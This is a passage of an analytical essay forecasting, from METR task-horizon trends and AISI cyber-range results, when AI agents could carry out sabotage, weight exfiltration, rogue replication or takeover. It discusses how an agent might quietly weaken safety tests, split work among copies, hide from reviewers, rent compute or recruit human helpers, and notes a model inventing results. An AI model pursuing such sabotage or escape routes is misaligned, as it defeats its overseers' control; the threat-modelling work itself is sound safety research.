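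The essay's best guess, however, was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. To allow for a slowdown, one can calculate the growth before and after it separately. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for a year after September 2026 and every seven months after that. It passes 167 hours before the slowdown starts, so the one-month date stays at April 2027. By September 2027 it is about 400 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours takes another 16 months, which moves the one-year date to January 2029. A slowdown therefore does little to delay short plans unless it begins soon.

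### How much does a wrong horizon cost?

Suppose the relevant horizon for a harmful plan is shorter than METR's figure by a factor $k$, because the plan needs other skills or more reliability. Replacing $H$ with $H/k$ gives

$$W = D \log_2\frac{L}{H} + D \log_2 k$$

Shortening the horizon by a factor of $k$ delays the forecast date by $D \log_2 k$, where $D$ is the doubling time, however long the plan is. A fivefold cut adds 2.3 doublings, which take 8 months at a 3.6-month doubling time and 16 months at a 7-month one. A hundredfold cut adds 6.6 doublings, which take 24 and 47 months. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50%, which shortened horizons by a factor of four to six in METR's 2025 data, adds seven to nine months at the 3.6-month doubling time.

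Naam gives a measured value for this factor. At 80% success, he finds that trend-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Correcting for these gaps requires 5.0 or 5.4 more doublings, which delays the date by 18 or 19 months at the fast pace. Because he compares extrapolations with real work, his factors include any extrapolation error as well as the difference between kinds of task.

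Errors in the human timings are much smaller. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make the date one to two months earlier at the fast pace.

For long plans, an error in the doubling time moves the date more than an equal error in the horizon. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, a twofold error in the horizon moves the date for a one-year plan by 3.6 months, while a twofold error in the doubling time moves it by 20 months. The difference is smaller for shorter plans. Doubling $D$ adds as much time as a correction of $k = L/H$, which is 50 for a working year but only about 4 for a working month. For a plan of a month or less, whether the horizon applies therefore matters at least as much as how fast it is growing.

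All of this assumes that $k$ stays constant. Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. If so, the relevant horizon doubles more slowly than METR's. For example, if METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and $k$ doubles every 12, the relevant horizon doubles every 5.1 months. The delay then grows with the length of the plan, so a forecaster who measured $k$ once and added a fixed number of months would get a date that was too early.

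The same formula covers a temporary burst of growth. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. Even if growth then returned to the slower pace, agents would reach each longer horizon about two years sooner than the old trend implied.

### What horizon is long enough?

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, has the best-documented record of extrapolating to a chosen threshold. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning a system that can develop software almost without human help. Although this is a capability milestone rather than a harmful plan, choosing the threshold raises the same problem, because no one has observed the horizon at which such a system appears. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, first set the threshold at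 a three-year horizon and later lowered it to one year.

That change removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 11 months if it is seven months. The project's assumption about acceleration matters much more. Its model uses a "doubling difficulty growth factor" to set whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

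A simplified version shows why. Let the next doubling take time $D$ and each later one take $r$ times as long as the one before. Reaching a threshold that is $n$ doublings away then takes

$$W = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

The table starts from 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Time for each doubling | Wait until a one-year horizon | Wait until a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less than the last | 13 months | 14 months |
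| 10% less than the last | 16 months | 19 months |
| Same as the last | 20 months | 26 months |
| 10% more than the last | 26 months | 36 months |

If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite within a finite time, which is 36 months for a 10% reduction. Under strong acceleration, a forecaster needs only a rough idea of how long a harmful plan is, because assuming one year rather than three hardly changes the date. If growth slows, the same choice moves the date by most of a year. Kwa sees a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, which implies that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. He adds that there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be.

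The project's published dates have moved a long way in both directions. AI 2027 originally put human-level AI in 2027. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project's December 2025 model put the automated coder at May 2031. He attributes the roughly four-year delay to physical limits the new model took into account, such as shortages of electricity and chips.

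In November 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, as Zvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, changed his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a system able to take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters who took part now expect this milestone in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

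The largest single reason for the change in date was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. As the formula implies, new evidence about the growth rate moved the date by years, whereas a threefold change in the threshold moves it by months.

Anthropic's redactions make the evidence behind such a large revision hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report leaves out too much. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wants far more concrete evidence made public. Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks the forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

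Lifland also worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, between February and November 2027. At a 3.6-month doubling time, METR's public trend gives 50% horizons of about 105 hours at the start of that period and 590 hours, or three and a half working months, at the end. The public trend alone supports a takeover that soon only if a plan of at most a few months' work is enough. Otherwise the forecast depends on AI research accelerating further, or on unreleased models being well ahead of the public ones.

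## How long are the plans that sabotage, exfiltration or takeover would need?

No one has timed a person carrying out a complete plan for sabotage, exfiltration, rogue replication or takeover, so plan length is the least measured quantity in the forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the closest thing to a measurement. It estimates that a skilled person would need about 20 hours to work through a small, weakly defended company network and take data from it, which is half the 40-hour horizon of the best public agent. There is no figure for takeover, but a single act of sabotage could take far less time than the network attack, and rogue replication would probably take longer.

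If a harmful plan might take anywhere from 20 to 2,000 hours, that uncertainty alone spreads the forecast date over 6.6 doublings of the task horizon, or two years at a 3.6-month doubling time.

### What counts towards a plan's length?

A plan's length is the time a skilled human would spend working on it, which can be much shorter than the calendar time it takes. A plan might involve ten hours of work and three months of waiting, say for a company to finish training its next model. Only the ten hours count when comparing the plan with a time horizon. But the agent still has to be running when the wait ends, remember what it was waiting for, and adjust to any changes. METR's self-contained tasks don't test any of this, so a plan with long pauses could be harder for an agent than a self-contained task with the same working time.

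#### Work that copies can share

A time horizon counts only serial labour, as Kwa points out in his note for METR, but copies of an agent could do parts of many plans at the same time. Two numbers then describe the plan: the total work $T$, and the critical path $S$, which is the longest chain of steps where each step needs the result of the one before. If $n$ copies of an agent share the work, and no copy sits idle while a step is ready, the plan takes at most

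$$S + \frac{T-S}{n}$$

hours at human speed. Take an invented plan with 2,000 hours of total work and a critical path of 200 hours. Fifty copies would finish it in at most 236 hours at human speed. If each copy worked five times as fast as a person, that would be about two days for a working year's worth of labour.

The forecast date depends heavily on how long the harmful plan is assumed to be. If agents' time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 200 hours in eight months and 2,000 hours in 20 months.

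The required horizon could be even shorter than 200 hours if one agent can hand its work to the next with good notes. The horizon would then only have to cover the longest stretch that a single agent must do itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case where this kind of handover already happened. One AI model used the progress a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. That is only one observation, and somebody still has to divide a large plan into pieces, check them and fit them together. This coordination takes longer as the plan grows, and it is harder to split among copies.

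#### What the agent knows already

Working time also depends on who does the work, and METR measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer. If insiders are 5 to 18 times faster, as METR found on its own code, mistakenly using an insider's estimate would make the forecast date too early by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months.

An agent that has spent weeks on a company's systems, with access to its documents and old messages, might be closer to the insider than to the newcomer. Models also have broader knowledge than any one person. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests up to October 2025, found that the best models outscored PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. If a plan drew on three specialist fields, a person might spend months learning two of them, and counting those months would overstate how hard the plan is for a model.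 Human hours would understate the difficulty if the plan relied on something that people do quickly and models do badly.

#### Work that people do for the agent

METR asks whether a three-year horizon assumes a manager's usual feedback. The question has no clear answer for a hidden plan, because the agent would get no advice on the plan itself but could still get plenty of help with the ordinary work around it. People at an AI company restart crashed machines, review code and grant access to systems, and an agent that advanced its plan under cover of an assigned project would benefit from this work.

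Only the part of the plan that the agent has to do itself should be compared with its task horizon, and the length of that part depends on where the agent starts. An agent that already has permission to read a model's weights faces a much shorter task than one that must first get it. Colleagues might also notice what the agent is doing, so it would have to do extra work to hide it. Benchmarks of self-contained tasks can't show whether hiding adds more work than the agent's starting position saves.

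### Sabotage

The shortest harmful plan is a single act of sabotage within a job the agent already has. For example, an agent assigned to write a safety test could write a weak one. This need not take longer than writing a good test, so the length of the task is no barrier to sabotage for an agent that can already do the work. The difficult part is hiding the sabotage from reviewers, and the time a human would take is a poor guide to how hard that is.

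Sabotage can also be a campaign of many small acts. If agents did 200 pieces of safety research over several months and spent 15 extra minutes on each to make the result less useful, the sabotage would total 50 hours, but no single act would take longer than 15 minutes. The best agents' time horizons had passed that length by the end of 2024. The campaign would need consistency, since separate copies, perhaps without a shared memory, would have to work toward the same goal. If every copy had the same inclination, they could do this without communicating, and there would be no overall plan whose length could be measured.

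METR considered sabotage of an AI developer when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, but left it out of its later assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It did so because it had found the kinds of sabotage to cover harder to define, and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer. METR still regards the threat as serious, because undetected sabotage could weaken people's ability to prevent a takeover later.

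Other tests of sabotage measure whether models are inclined to attempt it. For example, AISI has evaluated whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Inclination may well be more useful to measure for short acts of sabotage. Agents' task horizons are already long enough for these, so extrapolating the trend doesn't help forecast when agents could carry them out.

### Exfiltration and network intrusion

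The best evidence on the length of any harmful plan comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which researchers test multi-step attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" models a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

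AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step chain, or about 38 minutes per step. In AISI's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps across all ten. No model had finished the range before, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

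AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. With only ten attempts each, the true success rates remain very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10 and roughly 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10, so these results alone do not establish that the newer version was better.

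#### Do the results fit the time horizons?

These runs roughly test the forecast's central assumption, that an agent's horizon predicts its success on a harmful plan. METR estimates that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. On METR's logistic curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on a 20-hour task 46% of the time, assuming a slope of $\beta = 0.79$, which makes the 80% horizon about a sixth of the 50% horizon. Both of Mythos Preview's results are compatible with that rate.

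Opus 4.6 fits less well. Its 12-hour horizon implies a 40% success rate, yet it completed none of its ten attempts, which would happen less than 1% of the time at that rate. With a horizon of 5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the chance rises to about 6%. Either METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was too high for this kind of work, or the range is harder than a typical 20-hour task. If the 12-hour horizon is right, the range would have to be as hard as a task of at least 45 hours for ten failures to have even a 5% chance.

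AISI's figure of 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is an estimate and could easily be wrong. In its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on judgement for the rest. If its estimates are about as accurate as those of METR's researchers, which are usually within a factor of four of the actual time, "The Last Ones" could take a person anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. An error of that size would move the forecast date seven months earlier or later.

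#### How close is this to stealing a model?

The range roughly resembles exfiltration of a model's weights, since both end with protected data leaving a network, but it omits several difficulties. The 20 hours do not include getting into the network. The tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Model weights are also very large files, and to keep running, an agent would need somewhere to put them.

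An agent working inside an AI company could need a shorter plan than the one in the range, however, because its job may already give it some of the access that the simulated attacker had to gain step by step. Twenty hours is a reasonable central guess for an agent that starts with ordinary access to a badly protected network, but exfiltration plans could be shorter or longer.

AISI's harder range, "Zero Energy", shows how quickly this evidence stops applying as networks become better defended. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI saying that it has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route to compromise. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra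 and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Neither The Straits Times nor Help Net Security estimates how long a person would need to complete this range. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions five months, but that is how long AISI took to design, build and secure the test. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, presumably in a fast run, since Help Net Security puts that model's median at 15.4 hours. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours. Running time cannot stand in for a human baseline, because the two models spent very different amounts of time on the same plan.

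The task length implied by METR's horizon is puzzling because it appears to be shorter than the 20 hours AISI estimated for a network with much weaker security. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by the usual factor, it is 7 to 10 hours. Success in every run suggests the task was no longer than that, unless there were very few runs.

A fault in the range may be part of the explanation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines meant to block access, which shortened the plan by an unknown amount. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Astra's horizon for network attacks may still be much longer than its horizon on METR's suite, which would fit the rapid growth in cyber horizons that AISI has measured. If so,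 a forecaster who compared METR's 40 hours with a human estimate for this range would predict too late a date.

### Rogue replication

Rogue replication starts once exfiltration is complete. METR described this threat in November 2024 and counts avoiding shutdown as part of the ability that rogue replication requires.

After acquiring resources, agents that escaped would have to maintain them for as long as they wanted to survive, by paying for computing power, replacing machines they lost and responding to attempts to stop them. This upkeep has no fixed length, so it is better described by the hours it takes each week. At two hours a week, it would add up to about 100 hours in a year without any piece exceeding two hours. The horizon an agent needs then depends on whether each week's upkeep is routine or whether problems build on one another, as they do when an opponent is learning too.

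The available tests cover pieces of the process. Success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These were simplified tasks, and AISI had no evidence at the time that models were spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. Over about the same period, success on AISI's software tasks of at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. The replication tests therefore look about as hard as software tasks of about an hour. METR's curve gives a similar length. If the best model in the tests had GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a 60% success rate corresponds to a task of about 80 minutes.

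Adding up such pieces would underestimate the whole. According to METR, the remaining difficulty is operating against opposition, such as law enforcement and corporate fraud-prevention teams. It expects this to require much greater reliability in operations much more complex than those in its tests. It also notes that agents that solved hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

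METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to giving a minimum length for this plan. METR projected that OpenAI's agents would have a 50% horizon of under 20 hours six months later, even on pessimistic assumptions, and judged that this was still too short for catastrophic harm through rogue replication or the automation of AI research. METR based this judgement on its experience with agents in real use, not on timing the steps of a replication plan. The best public agents have since passed 20 hours, so this minimum is no longer reassuring, and no one has published a maximum to replace it.

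A related plan, rogue deployment, may well be shorter. It is the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, and it involves agents running inside an AI company without its permission. Agents that took computing power from their developer would not have to buy any or move the weights past the company's defences, but they would still have to hide from people entitled to inspect the machines.

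### Takeover

Forecasters do not usually estimate how many working hours a takeover would take. METR assesses the risk by looking for precursors. If AI systems can neither replicate without permission nor speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, though it allows for other routes, including sabotage. An evaluator can use this method to give some reassurance while the precursors are absent, but not to estimate how much work a takeover would still require once they are present.

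The AI Futures Project's forecasts also depend on AI automating its own development. The project sets horizon thresholds for an automated coder, and Lifland expresses his worry about losing control in calendar time. Neither includes an estimate of how many hours a person would need to take over the world, and it is hard to see what such an estimate could be based on. The nearest human comparisons, such as founding a giant company or seizing control of a state, involved many people, and historians record their duration in years.

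A scale based on one person's working time also has a limit. A 40-year career comes to about 80,000 hours, so no individual could provide a baseline for a longer task, and the unit has no direct meaning beyond that length. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, an agent's horizon would pass 80,000 hours after 11 doublings, or a little over three years at 3.6 months each.

The forecast date for takeover depends heavily on how far agents can divide the work, as two hypothetical cases show. Both assume that takeover would need the labour of 1,000 people for five years. If agents could not divide any of it, the plan length would be 10 million hours, which the horizon would reach in early 2032. If copies could divide it into pieces of one working month, the date would be April 2027. The first case is unrealistic because 1,000 people do divide their work, and the second ignores the coordination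 needed to hold such an effort together. There is no evidence for choosing a point between them.

Researchers can at least test smaller versions of these plans. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 20 contained scenarios with 20 cases each, in which agents pursue harmful objectives while a monitoring model checks their actions. An agent counts as out of control in a case only if it completes the objective and escapes detection. The researchers combined tests of motive, capability and evasion into a single score for each of 13 models, and this score correlated strongly with how often the model went out of control in the scenarios ($r = 0.84$).

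Huang and colleagues chose simulation because loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when it may be too late to reverse. For the same reason, researchers cannot measure the length of a takeover by watching one. Huang and colleagues record whether an agent succeeds in each scenario, but not how long a person would take. Timing people on the same scenarios would be a practical way to get baselines for some parts of a takeover, but it would not show how many parts a takeover requires.

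### Can the duration of human plots fill the gap?

Records exist of how long many past harmful projects took. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, uses such records to classify the people who might misuse AI. One of the six attributes it uses is "time horizon", meaning how long someone pursues a harmful objective, including preparation. This is unrelated to METR's measure. The attribute has five levels, from impulsive acts lasting under a day to campaigns of six months or more.

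For physical attacks, Zhang draws on the American Terrorism Study, which has usable timings for 272 of its 1,360 cases. About 5% of the plots took less than a day to plan, one in five took ten days or less, and 98% took three years or less. Zhang lists quartile boundaries of 20, 95 and 285 days, so the median is 95 days and the middle half of cases runs from 20 to 285 days, not from 20 to about 95 days as Zhang states.

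Converting the median into a plan length requires knowing how many people took part and how much of each day they spent on the plot, which these data do not include. One person working an hour a day for 95 days would put in 95 hours. Four people working full time for the same period would put in nearly 2,200. The difference is 4.5 doublings, or 16 months of the forecast, and it comes entirely from guesses about those two numbers. The plotters may also have spent much of their time on physical preparations that have no counterpart in a plan carried out by software.

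For cyber attacks, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before being detected. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months. Dwell time ends at detection, whether or not the intruder has finished, so it is an even worse measure of the work involved than the planning times are. Zhang acknowledges that the two datasets cover different phases of an operation and uses them only as relative guides. They are reasonable for sorting human attackers into levels, but not for comparison with an agent's horizon.

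Dwell time is more useful as an estimate of how long a plan could run before anyone stopped it. More than half of the intruders in Mandiant's data went undetected for over a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on "Zero Energy" took less than a day. An agent may be easier to notice than a careful human intruder, and developers probably watch their own systems more closely than the average company. Still, the comparison suggests that defenders working at the typical 2025 pace would often detect an agent only after it had finished.

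The table sets out the best evidence for each plan.

| Plan | Best evidence of length | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One act of sabotage | Little or no time beyond an assigned task | Reasoning only, and length is not the main difficulty |
| Sabotage campaign | No estimate in working hours | METR found it hard to define which acts to include |
| Data theft from a weakly defended network | About 20 hours, for "The Last Ones" | One expert estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of four; excludes getting into the network |
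| Intrusion into a hardened network | No human estimate for "Zero Energy" | Running times and success rates only, with a fault that made the range easier |
| Exfiltration of model weights | "The Last Ones" is the closest comparison | Indirect, and the length depends on the access the agent already has |
| Rogue replication | More than 20 hours, in METR's judgement | Expert judgement without timed steps; AISI's tests cover simplified pieces |
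| Takeover | None | No comparable human task exists to time |

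## Do horizons measured on software tasks hold for the other skills such plans need?

Software horizons are a fair guide to how well models do at mathematics, science questions and hacking, where other tests show similar levels or similar growth. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter in 2025, so software horizons are a poor guide to that skill. METR's tasks don't test persuasion. A harmful plan might need any of these skills. How much a weak skill delays the plan depends on whether the agent can work around it and how quickly the skill improves.

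### How do horizons compare across domains?

METR applied its method to nine benchmarks in July 2025. An early version compared its software tasks with graduate-level science questions, a mathematics contest, questions about videos, Tesla's self-driving software and OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. On most of these, models' horizons were roughly similar to the hour and a half they then reached on software, but on OSWorld they were about a hundred times shorter. Across the nine benchmarks, the median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months.

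Each benchmark in the early comparison had some grounding in human data, though that need not mean a timed attempt at every task. A typical human time and a model's overall score are enough for a rough horizon, because one can run the logistic curve backwards. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives the numbers for OSWorld at about that time. People took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded at 73% of them, while the best systems scored a little over 40%. Suppose that every task takes the median time, that the score is 41%, and that the slope is the 0.79 used earlier for software. Then

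$$\ln h = \ln 112 + \frac{\ln(0.41/0.59)}{0.79}$$

which gives a horizon $h$ of about 70 seconds. That is 93 times shorter than the 110 minutes METR measured for o3 on software. If the tasks that people failed were simply broken, the systems solved 56% of the sound ones, and the horizon rises to about two and a half minutes, 43 times shorter than o3's. Both results fall inside METR's range of 40 to 100.

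In his note for METR, Kwa blames the gap on weaknesses such as poor perception. He also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes.

Computer use has probably improved a great deal since 2025. If a two-minute horizon had doubled every four months from July 2025, it would have reached about 23 minutes by September 2026, which is still only about a hundredth of the best public agent's 40-hour horizon on software tasks. OSWorld could hardly confirm this projection, since half its tasks take people less than two minutes.

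*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts how long tasks take people from how well models perform on them, without using human timings. It finds an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes for the best models it covers, doubling roughly every seven months. The method takes less effort than timing people, but it is a weak test of whether horizons carry over between domains. It would tend to rate a task that is quick for people but hard for models as a long task, which hides the mismatch seen on OSWorld.

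### Where does length fail to predict difficulty?

A horizon means very little on some tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs, each with the price a client paid. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Price may reflect a client's budget or urgency as much as the work involved, but the result is awkward for METR because its measure should do best on software jobs.

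Questions about long videos are a poor measure of task horizon because a person has to watch an hour of video to answer a question about it, even if the answer lies in a single scene. The human time therefore depends mostly on the recording's length, and a model that answers correctly hasn't shown that it can carry out an hour of connected work. Searching a 10-million-word document is also divisible work, which METR doesn't count as one long task. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 667 hours, or four working months, to read it. An agent looking for passwords in a company's files could divide up the search and get through months of human reading without having a horizon of months.

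In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers the whole exercise flawed, beginning with the choice to rate difficulty by how long tasks take humans. That objection goes too far for METR's own suite, where success falls steadily as human time rises. It is fair for a new domain until someone has checked for the same pattern there, because without that pattern the waiting-time formula has no meaningful horizon to start from.

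### How fast are cyber horizons growing?

Of the skills a harmful plan needs, network intrusion has the best measurements separate from software tasks. AISI, which also built "The Last Ones", has a suite of "narrow" cyber tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI rates each task by the time an expert would need, and reports the task length at which a model limited to 2.5 million tokens per task succeeds 80% of the time. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

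In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the public the same figure. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months for growth since late 2024. At that rate horizons grow 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

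Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. At the February pace, a 16-minute horizon in September 2025 would have grown to about 50 minutes by May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks, rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

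The suite can't settle that question, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and it has too few long tasks to measure an 80% horizon reliably. A model that solves only 80% of tasks that long would still have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six in the suite. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a similar problem with other cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but both scored so close to the maximum on those benchmarks that the gap was hard to see.

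The token limit also lowers the measured horizons. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit probably also makes horizon growth look slower than it is.

AISI's horizons look short beside METR's headline figures partly because AISI requires 80% success and METR's figures use 50%. If the ratio between 50% and 80% horizons is the same as on METR's software tasks, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes corresponds to 64 to 96 minutes at 50%. If a forecaster compared the 16 minutes directly with a 50% software horizon, most of the apparent gap between cyber and software skills would come from the different success rates. When AISI recalculated METR's trend at 80% success, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. Cyber and software skills therefore seem to have grown at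 about the same pace before the jump.

The other important limit is that the tasks are "narrow". Each is self-contained, and together they cover only some of the skills used in a real attack. AISI tests longer attacks on its cyber ranges, but in May 2026 it had only two ranges and did not use them to estimate horizons.

### Which skills does a harmful plan combine?

An agent trying to escape its developer and keep running would need to write software, break into protected systems, and obtain money or computing power. It might also have to judge when people were becoming suspicious or persuade them to help. METR's task suite covers coding well and includes some of the skills needed to break into systems.

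For intrusion, METR's software horizon may even be too low. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models, given only the objective, broke into the hardened range without human help. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that no earlier AISI range had elicited. Some of this work is closer to research than to routine programming.

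The simulated network was small, though, and unlike most company networks, it used no cloud services. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because the feature did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

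Handling money and computing power is harder to classify. An agent that can rent machines through a programming interface is doing something close to software work, but one that has to use websites designed for people needs visual computer-use skills. It may also have to stretch a small budget, and Witkin notes that METR acknowledges few of its tasks involve using a limited resource efficiently.

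In the same list, METR acknowledges that none of its tasks involve other autonomous agents, and it expects that competing or coordinating with them would make tasks harder. A plan that requires persuasion has this difficulty, and human time is an odd way to measure it. A request for access to a server might take five minutes to write whether the recipient is trusting or suspicious, but its chance of success could be very different. Persuasion may therefore be another case, like SWE-Lancer and the long videos, where a horizon is the wrong measure.

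METR's November 2026 update has a little evidence on judgment, although it concerns research and not other people's reactions. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models that are weak at choosing research directions may not be weak at noticing that a colleague has become suspicious. But both kinds of judgment are hard to check automatically, and reinforcement learning has mostly improved skills where a computer can check the answer.

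### When does the weakest stage limit the whole plan?

In an invented example, a plan needs 30 hours of coding and intrusion, and the agent's horizon for that work is 40 hours. With the slope of 0.79, the agent has a 56% chance of completing it. The agent must also rent computers through websites built for people, and its horizon for that work is 50 times shorter, or 48 minutes. The table shows the agent's chance of completing both stages, assuming that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the other.

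| Length of website stage | Chance of completing that stage | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 86% | 48% |
| 48 minutes | 50% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 18% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 8% |

A five-minute website stage barely affects the plan's chance of success. At 36 minutes, the two stages are equally hard, because each takes up three-quarters of the agent's horizon for that kind of work. Beyond that point, the website stage is the main obstacle, even though it makes up only about 2% of the plan's hours. If the agent's horizon for website work doubles every 3.6 months, the agent would reach a 50% chance of completing a two-hour website stage after just under five months, and an eight-hour one after a year.

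The agent may be able to avoid the stage. If the same company rents out computers through a programming interface, renting them becomes software work, which has a horizon of 40 hours. An agent inside an AI company might already have enough computing power for its plan. The chance of success then returns to roughly 56%, and the weak skill has no effect on the date.

The agent could also hire a person to do the website stage. Opening an account is a self-contained job that someone could do without knowing what the account was for. But the agent would then have to find, instruct and pay the helper, which requires persuasion. The helper might also become suspicious and report the agent.

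People who use AI for attacks are less limited by its weak skills, because they can take over those stages themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes malicious use in which a model overstated its findings and invented results, so people had to check its work. The model could not reliably tell whether an attack had worked, and this weakness remains an obstacle to fully autonomous operations. An agent acting without human permission would have to catch such errors itself.

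Handing over a stage is much harder when the plan requires the weak skill throughout. Suppose that during each of the 30 hours of technical work, the agent has to spend two minutes judging whether anyone has noticed it, again with a 48-minute horizon. A helper could not make these judgments without following the whole operation. The agent has a 92% chance of getting any one judgment right. If a single mistake ends the plan and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all 30 right is about 10%. If all 30 judgments succeed or fail together, because the agent either understands its overseers or doesn't, the chance stays at 92%. Real cases would fall somewhere between.

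Results on "The Last Ones" suggest how much one obstacle can reduce a model's chance of completing an attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Although it got more than half as far as they did, it finished only one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven. An average skill level or an average number of steps can therefore make a complete attack look closer than it is.

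### Do domain gaps rule out a single date, or only delay it?

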